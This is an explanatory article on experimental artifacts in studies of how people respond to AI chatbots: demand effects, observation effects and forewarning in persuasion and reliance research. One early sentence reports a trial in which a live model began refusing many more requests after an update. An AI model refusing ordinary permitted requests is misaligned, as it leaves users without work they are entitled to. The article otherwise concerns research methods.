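# Experimental artifacts in studies of how people interact with AI

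## How studies of people using AI work, and how artifacts enter them

An experimental artifact is a change in a study's result caused by how researchers ran the study rather than by what they set out to measure. In AI research, artifacts matter most in experiments with human participants, who talk to an AI system or take its advice while researchers record what happens to their opinions and decisions. Most of these experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. AI developers, governments and academics want to know whether these conversations change people's minds, mislead them or make them stop checking what the AI tells them. Participants know they are in an experiment, so they may guess its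 purpose and try to give the researchers what they want, or try harder than usual because someone is recording their answers. Either reaction can affect the result.

### A typical study, step by step

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, followed the usual sequence in an unusually large study of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Through the online platform Prolific, they recruited crowdworkers, people who are paid to complete short online tasks such as research studies. Applicants had to pass a short writing test, and participants gave informed consent, meaning that they were told what taking part would involve and agreed to it. Consent is an ethical requirement, but the process also gives participants their first information about what the researchers want to find out.

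Participants then rated their agreement with a series of political statements from 0 to 100 and were randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or an appeal to evidence. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations could last from two to ten turns. Participants earned their fixed fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again. Some studies also contact people later to see whether a change has lasted, as Hackenburg and colleagues did after a month.

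The last step is debriefing, in which researchers explain the study's purpose and correct anything untrue they told participants. Google DeepMind's manipulation study had a cover story that included invented organisations and products, and its debriefing consisted of a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

Researchers can have participants talk to a live model or give them scripted replies. A script gives everyone the same replies but does not respond as a real chatbot would, while a live model never produces quite the same exchange twice. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which participants talk to a live model on a research platform, with its instructions, tone and reply length fixed in advance by the researchers. The platform also logs pauses and deletions as participants type. A live model may also change during a study. For *RCTs for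 Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running trials of AI assistance, and one had seen a model begin to refuse many more requests after an update.

### Persuasion, reliance and manipulation

Researchers use variations of this procedure to study three outcomes. Persuasion is a change in what people believe or do that results from an attempt to influence them. Reliance is how much people adopt an AI's output in their own answers or decisions, and overreliance is accepting that output when it is wrong. If an AI gives wrong advice on 20 questions and a participant follows it on 12 of them, the rate of overreliance is 60%. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning, for instance by inventing a deadline to rush a decision.

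Manipulation is harder to measure than persuasion, because a change in ratings looks the same whether a sound argument or a false alarm caused it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. They therefore call changes in belief and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" and separately count manipulative tactics in the model's messages.

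A test of the model alone cannot measure any of these outcomes. Developers commonly test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can show that a model writes false or threatening text, but whether the text changes anyone's mind depends on the reader. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that studies in which people label outputs as harmful use those people as measuring instruments and do not examine what people do with the model's help. Simulated users are also a weak substitute, since another program generates their reactions. Counting manipulative tactics in a model's messages is not enough either, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict how often the model changed people's minds.

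### Comparing two groups

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the treatment starts. Suppose 120 of 400 volunteers already favour a new tax. A coin toss for each volunteer will put roughly 60 supporters in each group and also balance traits that nobody recorded, such as stubbornness. The groups can become unbalanced if people later drop out for reasons connected with their group. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers replaced the missing ratings with those participants' first ratings, and their key results held.

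A control group shows what would have happened without the treatment. Suppose a minister defends the tax on the news on the day of a study, and this raises average support from 50 to 52 among people who did not argue with a chatbot. If support rises from 50 to 58 among people who did, the chatbot's effect is 6 points, not 8. The measured effect depends on what the control group does, so the choice of comparison affects the result. An active control does something similar to the treatment without the element being tested, such as chatting with the same model about an unrelated subject. Other studies use human persuaders as the comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with randomly chosen crowdworkers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

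Studies can report the same effect in percentage points or as a percent change, and the two can leave very different impressions. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 46% is 6 percentage points but a 15% increase. Persuasion researchers also use "percentage point" for differences on a 0–100 scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. In points, the effect rose from 8.34 to 10.60.

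The standard deviation (SD) measures how far answers typically fall from their average, and an effect in SDs is the average change divided by the SD. A shift of 6 points on a scale where answers have an SD of 30 is an effect of 0.2 SD. A shift of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale where answers have an SD of 1.5 is also 0.2 SD, so readers can compare studies that use different scales.

Odds ratios suit outcomes with only two values, such as signing a petition or not. The odds are the number of people who sign divided by the number who do not. If 50 of 100 people sign in the treatment group and 40 of 100 in the control group, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The same gap of 10 percentage points gives a much larger odds ratio when the action is rare. If 15 of 100 people sign in the treatment group and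 5 of 100 in the control group, the odds ratio is about 3.4.

### What an artifact does to the result

Artifacts, unlike random noise, don't shrink as the sample grows. Random errors, such as misreading a word or clicking a little too far to the right, fall in both directions and average out. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, chance typically moves the difference between the groups by about 3.5 points. With 10,000 in each group, it moves the difference by about a third of a point. An artifact that adds 5 points to the difference adds 5 points in both studies, so the larger study only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

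Limited external validity is a separate problem, in which a result may be correct for the people in the study but not hold for other people, settings or times. For example, a nine-minute conversation may really change the minds of paid participants in Britain, but a political campaign could learn little from that about voters who close the chat window after the first message.

Whether an effect is an artifact depends on the research question. For example, people who expect an AI to be clever may take its advice more seriously for that reason alone. This expectation confounds a study that tries to isolate the quality of the model's advice, but it is part of the effect in a study of what happens when people knowingly use a chatbot. According to Paskov and colleagues, the central choice in interpreting such expectations is whether to treat them as a confound or as part of the effect.

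Simple arithmetic shows when an artifact distorts a comparison. Each group's recorded average is the average it would have shown without the artifact, plus whatever the artifact added. Subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's gives:

**measured effect = true effect + (artifact in treatment group − artifact in control group)**

Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, derive the same relation for health trials that rely on what people say they eat. The bias in the estimated effect equals the average reporting error in the treatment group minus the average reporting error in the control group. If the two averages are equal, they cancel, but the errors may still make the estimate less precise.

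The numbers in the following table are invented. Without any artifact, average support for a policy would be 50 in the control group and 58 in the treatment group, so the true effect is 8 points.

| Artifact | Control average | Treatment average | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Adds 5 points in both groups | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| Adds 5 points in the treatment group only | 50 | 63 | 13 |
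| Adds 5 points in the control group only | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Removes 8 points in the treatment group only | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If everyone inflates their ratings by 5 points to please the researchers, the difference between the two groups' averages is still correct. But if only the people who talked to the chatbot do so, the estimate of how much it persuaded them will be 5 points too high.

Artifacts can also hide an effect. Participants who notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may lower their ratings in protest, which can hide a real change of 8 points. Control participants can also hide an effect if they learn that they are in the "no AI" group and work harder to prove that they can match the others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, describes this as compensatory rivalry. It makes the AI look less useful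 than it is. Control participants may instead lose heart and do less, which makes the AI look more useful than it is.

Drug trials deal with much of this by giving the control group a placebo. Nobody knows who has the real drug, so hope and suspicion affect both groups equally and cancel out in the comparison. In AI studies, participants can usually see whether they have an AI to talk to, and the specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed found that concealing this was often infeasible. Measuring participants before the conversation does not solve the problem either, because a reaction that begins during the conversation appears only in the second measurement.

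Researchers cannot always predict the direction of an artifact. In the trial of aid payments reported in *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (2023), the researchers thought that participants might over-report or under-report, and that the treatment and control groups might differ in this, so they estimated the artifact separately for each group.

The trial's own data do not contain the answer, because they include only the recorded outcomes, not the true ones. To correct for this, nutrition researchers can run a separate validation study that compares the salt people report eating with the salt in their urine. Ackerman and colleagues warn that even this correction may fail if people in the validation study misreport differently from those in the trial. Persuasion researchers have no laboratory test for what someone really thinks of a tax, so they have to work indirectly,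 by changing a feature of the study and checking whether the result changes.

### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists sort the possible faults of a study by the conclusion that each fault undermines.

- Internal validity is the extent to which the treatment, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups in the study.
- Construct validity is the extent to which the treatment and the measurements correspond to the ideas that the researchers name, such as "persuasion" or "trust".
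- External validity is the extent to which the result holds for other people, settings and times.

Artifacts can threaten more than one kind of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists participants' guesses about a study's purpose under construct validity, and rivalry and the effects of being observed under internal validity. Treating guesses as a problem of construct validity makes sense for opinion ratings. If participants raise their ratings to please the researchers, the conversation did cause the higher ratings, but the ratings no longer measure opinion, and random assignment does not prevent this.

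### Who uses the results

AI developers use these studies in decisions about releasing new models. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases. It checks the model against "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The level for manipulation, which the company labels exploratory, covers models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. A model that reaches that level needs safeguards and a documented safety argument before external release, while a model below every threshold counts as an acceptable risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four risk domains, with weapons,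 cybersecurity and AI research. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its experiments with participants as the foundation for testing its models for manipulation. An artifact that shifts a result by a few points in either direction could therefore affect how the company judges a model.

Governments both run such studies and create demand for them. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with academics from Oxford, MIT and other universities to run Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and that laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. These laws do not always require human participants, but they make the quality of evaluations a matter of public policy.

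METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out during one trial of AI assistance in biology. METR adds that researchers do not yet know whether trials in that field overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them.

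## Demand characteristics: acting on a guess about the study's purpose

Demand characteristics are cues in a study that let participants guess its purpose and act on the guess. These cues can come from the study's advertisement, the consent form, the wording of a question or the order of the tasks. A demand effect is the resulting change in behaviour or answers, such as a rating inflated to please the researchers.

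### Orne's demonstrations

Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, ran into the problem while studying hypnosis. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes his search for a task so dull or pointless that unhypnotised people would refuse it or soon give up. In one attempt, each participant received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and had to add up neighbouring numbers, with 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up waiting after five and a half hours. The team then told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. People still carried on for several hours, and afterwards explained that they had taken the task for a test of endurance or something similar.

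In a smaller demonstration, an experimenter asked some casual acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, asked them to do five push-ups. They typically asked why. Other acquaintances, who received the same request after agreeing to take part in a short experiment, typically asked where to do them.

These trials were informal, with three or four people in a group, and they show obedience rather than biased results. Orne traced both to volunteers' wish to be good subjects and their hope, shared with the researcher, that the study will be useful to science. Many asked at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Once such volunteers have guessed the hypothesis, helping means behaving as it predicts.

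Orne's laboratory tested this more directly with an experiment on sensory deprivation, the effects of cutting people off from sights and sounds. Participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so they were not deprived of anything. One group had a red panic button, while a control group of ten had no button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the direction expected from sensory deprivation on 13 of 14 measures, and six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10% threshold. The trappings of a deprivation study had produced some of its usual results, though the sample was too small to estimate the size of the effect.

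Orne also noted that if researchers give a test twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". Most studies of AI persuasion contain this cue, for example when participants rate a policy before and after a chatbot argues for it. But Orne suspected that cues have the most influence when they convey the study's purpose without making it obvious. Participants who become fully conscious of what the researcher expects may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

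### Knowledge, motivation and strategy

In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush distinguish what participants know about the hypothesis, whether they want to go along with it, and how they go about it. Participants may know the hypothesis, be mistaken about it or have none in mind. Those who have one in mind may want to comply or resist, so their responses can push a result either way. In a hypothetical study that expects a chatbot to raise support for a sugar tax, participants who guess the hypothesis may report more support to comply with it or less to resist it.

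| Participant's guess | Wants to help the researchers | Wants to defy the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| "They expect my support to rise" (correct) | Reports more support | Reports less support |
| "They expect me to resist the chatbot" (mistaken) | Reports less support | Reports more support |

A participant can meet the demand in several ways. Faking means giving an answer one knows is untrue. Imagining means deliberately calling up the expected experience, as readers do when they let a novel frighten them. People may also produce a real experience to fit their expectations without noticing that they are doing so, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control. They cite an experiment in which participants had to say whether samples of distilled water contained salt. None of the samples did, but about 30% of participants later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had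 tasted it.

Demand effects can occur without lying. A cooperative participant in a persuasion study might read the chatbot's messages with unusual goodwill and sincerely come to agree with them, even though the same person might have dismissed them at home.

Participants who know the hypothesis and want to support it must also be able to tell which answer would help. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, point out that participants in a survey experiment usually see only one version of the material. To support the hypothesis on purpose, they would have to identify the experimental part of the questionnaire, imagine the version other people saw and work out how the two groups should differ.

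Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good whatever the researcher expects, is easy to confuse with demand effects. Suppose researchers predict that people will follow a chatbot's medical advice without checking it. Participants who want to seem responsible will claim to check everything, which works against the hypothesis, while those who want to help the researchers will say they check very little.

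Experimenter expectancy is the effect of researchers' own expectations on how they treat participants or record results. Corneille and Lush describe a 2012 study by Doyen and colleagues that tested whether words associated with old age make people walk more slowly. Participants walked slower or faster depending on which result the experimenter expected. Online studies mostly prevent this influence because no experimenter is in the room to smile or hesitate, but the researchers' expectations can still show in the text participants read.

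### Experiments that reveal the hypothesis

Researchers can test for demand effects by telling a randomly chosen group of participants what the study is meant to show. If participants tend to help researchers get the result they want, the study's main effect should be larger in that group. Mummolo and Peterson did this in five surveys with more than 12,000 participants, three on the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk and two through the survey company Qualtrics. They repeated five well-known designs from political science. In one, participants read about a welfare recipient who was either unlucky or lazy. In another, they chose between news articles from outlets that favoured or opposed their party.

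The researchers hinted at the study's purpose to some participants and explicitly told others the hypothesis. In one survey, they told some people to expect a positive effect and others to expect a negative one. None of this reliably changed the results. The one borderline difference went against the hypothesis and did not recur in a second survey. The researchers then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answering in line with the hypothesis. The bonus changed the results in some experiments, but the researchers detected no difference when they combined all the experiments.

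The result might only mean that participants had not taken in the information. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, raises this objection, and Mummolo and Peterson's own checks partly support it. Without any information, 33% of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first news experiment, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share of correct guesses by only 19 percentage points. If only those additional people acted on the information, and each shifted their answer by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the group's average would move by 1.9 points, which is easy to miss. The checks may understate awareness, though, since people can read a hypothesis, act on it and forget it by the end of the survey.

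Inattention is a less convincing explanation of a later null result. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) recruited 2,254 participants through Prolific, as many studies of AI persuasion do. The tasks were a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Telling participants the study's hypothesis significantly changed their beliefs about its purpose, but there was no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

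Other experiments do find demand effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately varied what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, this information moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effect varies between studies, so the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study is likely to fall, is wider, from −0.46 to 0.89. In some settings, knowing the hypothesis makes people act against it. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated average and spread, about a quarter of them are below zero.

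Mummolo and Peterson's null results fall well within that range, so the two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Demand effects may be close to zero in political survey experiments with separate groups, but they may be larger in other settings. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the problem in economics, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that researchers can calculate bounds on the bias where doubts remain.

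Knowing a study's purpose may affect what people say they will do more than what they actually do. In *When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior*, Ji (2026) describes an experiment on messages about prediabetes in which 531 participants learned the study's true persuasive purpose, a false purpose or nothing about it. Those who learned the true purpose reported a stronger intention to look for information about prediabetes, but they were no more likely to look for it. Intentions also predicted behavior less well among people who thought they knew the hypothesis. An AI study that asks people whether they would sign a petition or check an answer could overstate the effect in the same way.

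Measuring behaviour does not fully remove the problem. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) criticises the common assumptions in research on computer use that automated procedures protect a study from some of the experimenter's biases and that demand characteristics mainly affect subjective ratings. Because of these assumptions, researchers often fail to control for demand when they measure performance. Demand also affects effort, as when Orne's participants added numbers for hours because someone had asked them to. In a trial of an AI assistant, people who guess that the assistant is supposed to help may work harder when they have it, and their scores will then reflect the extra effort as well as the assistant's help.

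### Could demand effects explain AI persuasion?

Doubts about demand have a long history in research on social influence. Orne suggested that participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who were meant to believe that they were giving a stranger electric shocks, may have seen through the deception and played a part. According to Corneille and Lush, Milgram responded angrily and asked whether the idea was scientifically useful or only a way of finding distrust and concealed motives everywhere. Milgram had a point, because a critic can always say that participants were only playing along. The claim that AI persuasion results are mainly demand effects can be tested by checking its premises separately. Participants must notice what the researchers expect, want to provide it and know how to, and the resulting distortion must be about as large as the reported effects.

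Participants could plausibly notice the study's purpose, since the repeated ratings are a cue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could also return for sessions on other issues, and the pattern would have been familiar by then. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to influence them. People who had received no warning averaged about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little above the midpoint. Many of them had noticed an attempt at persuasion, but that doesn't mean they knew what the researchers predicted. A participant might think the study is about whether chatbots are polite, or about which people can resist them.

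Researchers cannot reliably find out what participants guessed by asking them. Corneille and Lush cite an experiment by Nichols and Maner (2008) in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted knowing it when interviewed afterwards. Detailed questions can cause the opposite error by suggesting a hypothesis to people who had not thought of one.

The evidence that participants want to help is weaker. The meta-analysis found a small average tendency to help, with large differences between settings, and the 2025 experiments on Prolific found no such tendency. Mummolo and Peterson had trouble getting participants to help consistently, even when they paid them to. Paid participants may care more about finishing quickly, or about defending an opinion they already hold, than about supporting the researchers' hypothesis.

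AI persuasion studies are more vulnerable to demand effects than the experiments of Mummolo and Peterson, because their participants can more easily tell which response would help the researcher. Someone who has read only about a lazy welfare recipient has to imagine the unlucky one to work out what the study is comparing. In a before-and-after persuasion study, participants who have just spent ten minutes hearing the case for a policy need only move a slider further towards "support" than last time. The null results from political survey experiments therefore offer limited reassurance about before-and-after designs.

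Ratings after the conversation in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study had a standard deviation of about 27 points. By a rough conversion, the average demand effect in the meta-analysis, 0.21 standard deviations, would be just under 6 points on that scale. Participants who received no disclosure moved by 12.6 points, about twice as much. Demand is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, but it could, because the upper end of the prediction interval would be about 24 points.

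Comparing persuaders gives a better test. In the first experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, all participants in the treatment groups followed the same before-and-after procedure, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, conversations with randomly chosen crowdworkers raised agreement by 4.7 points and conversations with AI by 12.9 points. The cues about the study's purpose were much the same in both groups. If they produced the same demand effect in both, and if the crowdworkers' arguments did not themselves lower agreement with the policy, demand could account for at most 4.7 of the 12.9 points.

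The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption of equal demand. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, so its purpose may have been more obvious, and many participants may have realised that it was an AI and guessed that the study was about AI persuasion. In a further experiment, the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, to match the length and pace of elite debaters' messages. The limited AI had the same aim but was 4.2 points less persuasive, and no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the different kinds of persuader, the effect rose with the number of factual claims in the conversation. Demand could still explain this if participants felt that a longer case called for a bigger concession, but it is simpler to suppose that some of them found the additional claims convincing.

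### Real donations and ratings ten months later

When a study measures its outcome with a slider, participants can give the answer they think the researchers want without losing any money. The fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* instead measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give away. Some participants first talked about the charity Save the Children with either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, participants gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

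Real money makes a pure demand explanation less likely, especially since Mummolo and Peterson found that offering participants 25 cents did not reliably get them to cooperate. In the donation experiment, cooperative participants would have had to pay a similar amount themselves. But the stakes were low. People who would tear up their own work for hours to please an experimenter might well give up 20 pence, and people who want to look generous also have a reason to donate when a children's charity asks. The gap of 14.7 pence between the AI and the canvassers is harder to explain this way, because both groups had the same bonus and were asked the same question about the same charity.

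In September 2026 the researchers invited participants from all four experiments to return. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 rated their policies again, between five and ten months after the conversation (median ten months). Among those who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. AI remained 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans.

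The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain if people were merely saying what they thought was expected. This is a fair argument against the simplest demand explanation, in which someone nudges the slider to be helpful and then forgets about it. Such a person would have no reason to rate the policy higher than the control group ten months later. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked to AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked to humans, and the AI's advantage remained after correcting for people who did not return.

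Persistence is much weaker evidence of how large the original demand effect was. The follow-up would show 1.9 points if all 12.9 points were sincere and most of the change faded, as changes of opinion often do. It would show the same if 6 points were politeness that disappeared the next day and 6.9 were a sincere change that mostly faded, or if only 1.9 points were ever sincere and none of that faded. The data are consistent with all three explanations. For the same reason, the disappearance of the human persuaders' effect does not prove that their participants had only been polite.

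A lasting effect can also start with demand characteristics. Some participants may have listened with special goodwill because they were in a study and changed their minds permanently, and others may have stuck to an answer they first gave to be agreeable. The follow-up also repeated the original questions, so anyone who remembered the conversation encountered the same cues again. It seems unlikely that many people clearly remembered a 14-minute chat after ten months, but the remaining effect is small enough that a few who did might have influenced it.

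About four and a half months after the conversation, participants made a new choice about donating another £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on that choice. The lack of a detectable later effect is weak evidence that demand characteristics explain the original one. Fundraisers ask for money at the end of a conversation because the appeal is fresh, and a sincere donor in May may feel no obligation to give again in September.

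This evidence makes it very unlikely that demand effects account for all of the measured persuasion, but they could still have inflated the immediate shift by several points. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is more reliable than the absolute size of either effect.

### When a warning lowers the estimate

Demand may inflate persuasion, but forewarning, or telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them, can reduce it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured this in an experiment with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom in July 2026. Participants discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier study had found large effects, so that there would be an effect for forewarning to reduce.

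All participants talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about which group they were in. One group received no disclosure. A second group saw a card before the chat saying that their partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. A third group saw a card with the same label, which also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and was supposed to hide this aim. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, described its method and quoted part of its instructions word for word.

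Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and only 6.3 points with the full disclosure. After statistical adjustment, the full disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and its estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies. The label probably made no difference because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without the label, 98% said that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

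The reduction may be larger among people who absorbed the warning. Only 79% of the third group later remembered the disclosure of intent. If the card affected only those who remembered it, the researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

Participants who received the full disclosure seem to have argued back more. They reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's case more often than the others did, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with it, using phrases such as "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. These messages came before the final rating, which suggests that the disclosure changed how people took part in the conversation, not just how they set the slider at the end.

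But the warning was also a cue about the study. A participant who reads an "Important" notice about a chatbot's hidden aim may conclude that the researchers want to see whether people can resist it, and may resist to be helpful. Another may guess that the researchers expect persuasion, and hold out to prove them wrong or because they want to be honest, as Orne described. The experiment cannot separate these motives from ordinary scepticism towards a persuader caught hiding something. The result does count against the idea that participants mostly change in whatever way the persuader intends, since those with the clearest information about the intended change showed the least of it.

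The finding complicates informed consent. If researchers write in the consent form that "an AI will try to change your mind about a political issue," they forewarn participants, which may lower the study's estimate of how persuasive the AI is. If they mention only "a conversation about current affairs," they avoid the warning but tell participants less about what they are agreeing to, and must explain the rest in the debriefing.

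However, the drop from about 13 points to 6.3 does not show how large a drop a candid consent form would cause. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a package, and they cannot say how much of the reduction came from stating the intent, describing the method or revealing that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim. An ordinary consent form would state only the intent, and participants often read it quickly, whereas this card stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds and was followed by a banner about the chatbot's purpose. Participants in every group also knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even those without a disclosure had some warning.

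Whether the lower figure is biased depends on the situation the study is meant to represent. A covert influence operation would not announce its purpose, so a study with a very candid consent form could underestimate its effect. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but it has no general requirement to disclose persuasive intent, which is the disclosure that made the difference here. If a future law did require this, the figure for warned participants would be more realistic.

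## Effects of being observed and of expectations about AI

An observation effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being watched, recorded or assessed. Unlike a demand effect, it does not depend on a guess about the study's purpose. Suppose a study compares two page layouts for a chatbot, and a light shows that the webcam is on. A participant with no idea what the researchers expect may still look up a doubtful claim because she does not want anyone to see her make a careless mistake. If she looks it up because she guesses that the new layout is supposed to make people careful and wants to help the researchers, that is a demand effect. A cover story can prevent the demand effect but not the observation effect, since she can believe the story and still know that the camera is on.

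### The Hawthorne studies

Many researchers call the effect of being observed the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago. From 1924 to 1927, engineers varied the lighting in departments where women assembled telephone relays and wound wire coils, to find out whether better light raised output. According to textbooks, output rose after every change, even when the engineers restored the original poor light. The usual explanation was that the workers were responding to attention.

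Nobody had formally analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and experts thought they were lost, until Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The engineers always introduced new lighting on a Monday. Output rose sharply on Mondays whether or not the lighting changed, because it was always very low on Saturdays and the plant closed on Sundays. Output also fell when the engineers suspended the experiments for the summer, but in the second summer it also fell in two rooms that had already left the experiment. Levitt and List call the familiar descriptions of the data "entirely fictional".

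Levitt and List found weak evidence of an effect from being observed. Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before them, although this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Workers also responded more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to changes in daylight, but a change of one standard deviation in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

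### Nineteen studies and no single effect

Observation may still affect behavior, even though the original evidence was weak. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, collected 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one from health research. Twelve found at least some statistically significant effect, and five clearly found none. In eight studies of people who were observed or knew they were being studied, the pooled odds ratio was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41). If 50% of people do something when nobody is watching, that ratio implies that about 55% do it when observed.

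The effect of being observed varies widely. In one study, intensive care staff used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when they were observed covertly, and on 45% when they knew they were being observed. In another, obstetricians who knew that researchers were studying how accurately they estimated babies' weight before birth were no more accurate than in an earlier period. A plausible reason is that people can decide to clean their hands more often, but cannot improve their estimates just by deciding to. If so, participants in an AI study may check more answers when they are watched without getting better at recognising wrong ones.

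Observation effects can also fade. In a study of outpatient clinics, patients reported 13% better care when researchers sat in on consultations, but quality returned to its earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect, and proposed studying "research participation effects" more broadly, including those of recruitment and of answering questions. In a Swedish study, for example, 95% of people interviewed before an election voted, compared with 93% of those interviewed afterwards.

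Random assignment offers limited protection against the effects of being observed, because observation can change behavior in every group. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of waiting-room posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both groups while public health data showed a decline, and the researchers wondered whether the trial itself had caused the increase. An equal rise in both groups does not affect the difference between them, but studies of reliance on AI often report a rate, such as the share of wrong answers that people accept, and a shift in every group distorts that rate.

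### When someone reviews a person's use of AI

People may worry about looking lazy if they follow an AI's advice or old-fashioned if they reject it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested whether such worries change how people use AI even when another person's opinion has no effect on their pay. The 220 participants, recruited through Prolific in the United States, identified 50 blurred images by choosing from 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. After each answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. One randomly chosen round decided whether they received a $5 bonus, so they had a financial reason to follow good advice.

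Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to find out whether they had won. Half the participants also knew that the caller would review how often they had followed the AI and compare this with the average. Their rate of switching to the AI's answer was 4.5 percentage points lower than the control group's 44%. In rounds where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, the rate was 6.9 points lower than the control group's 79%.

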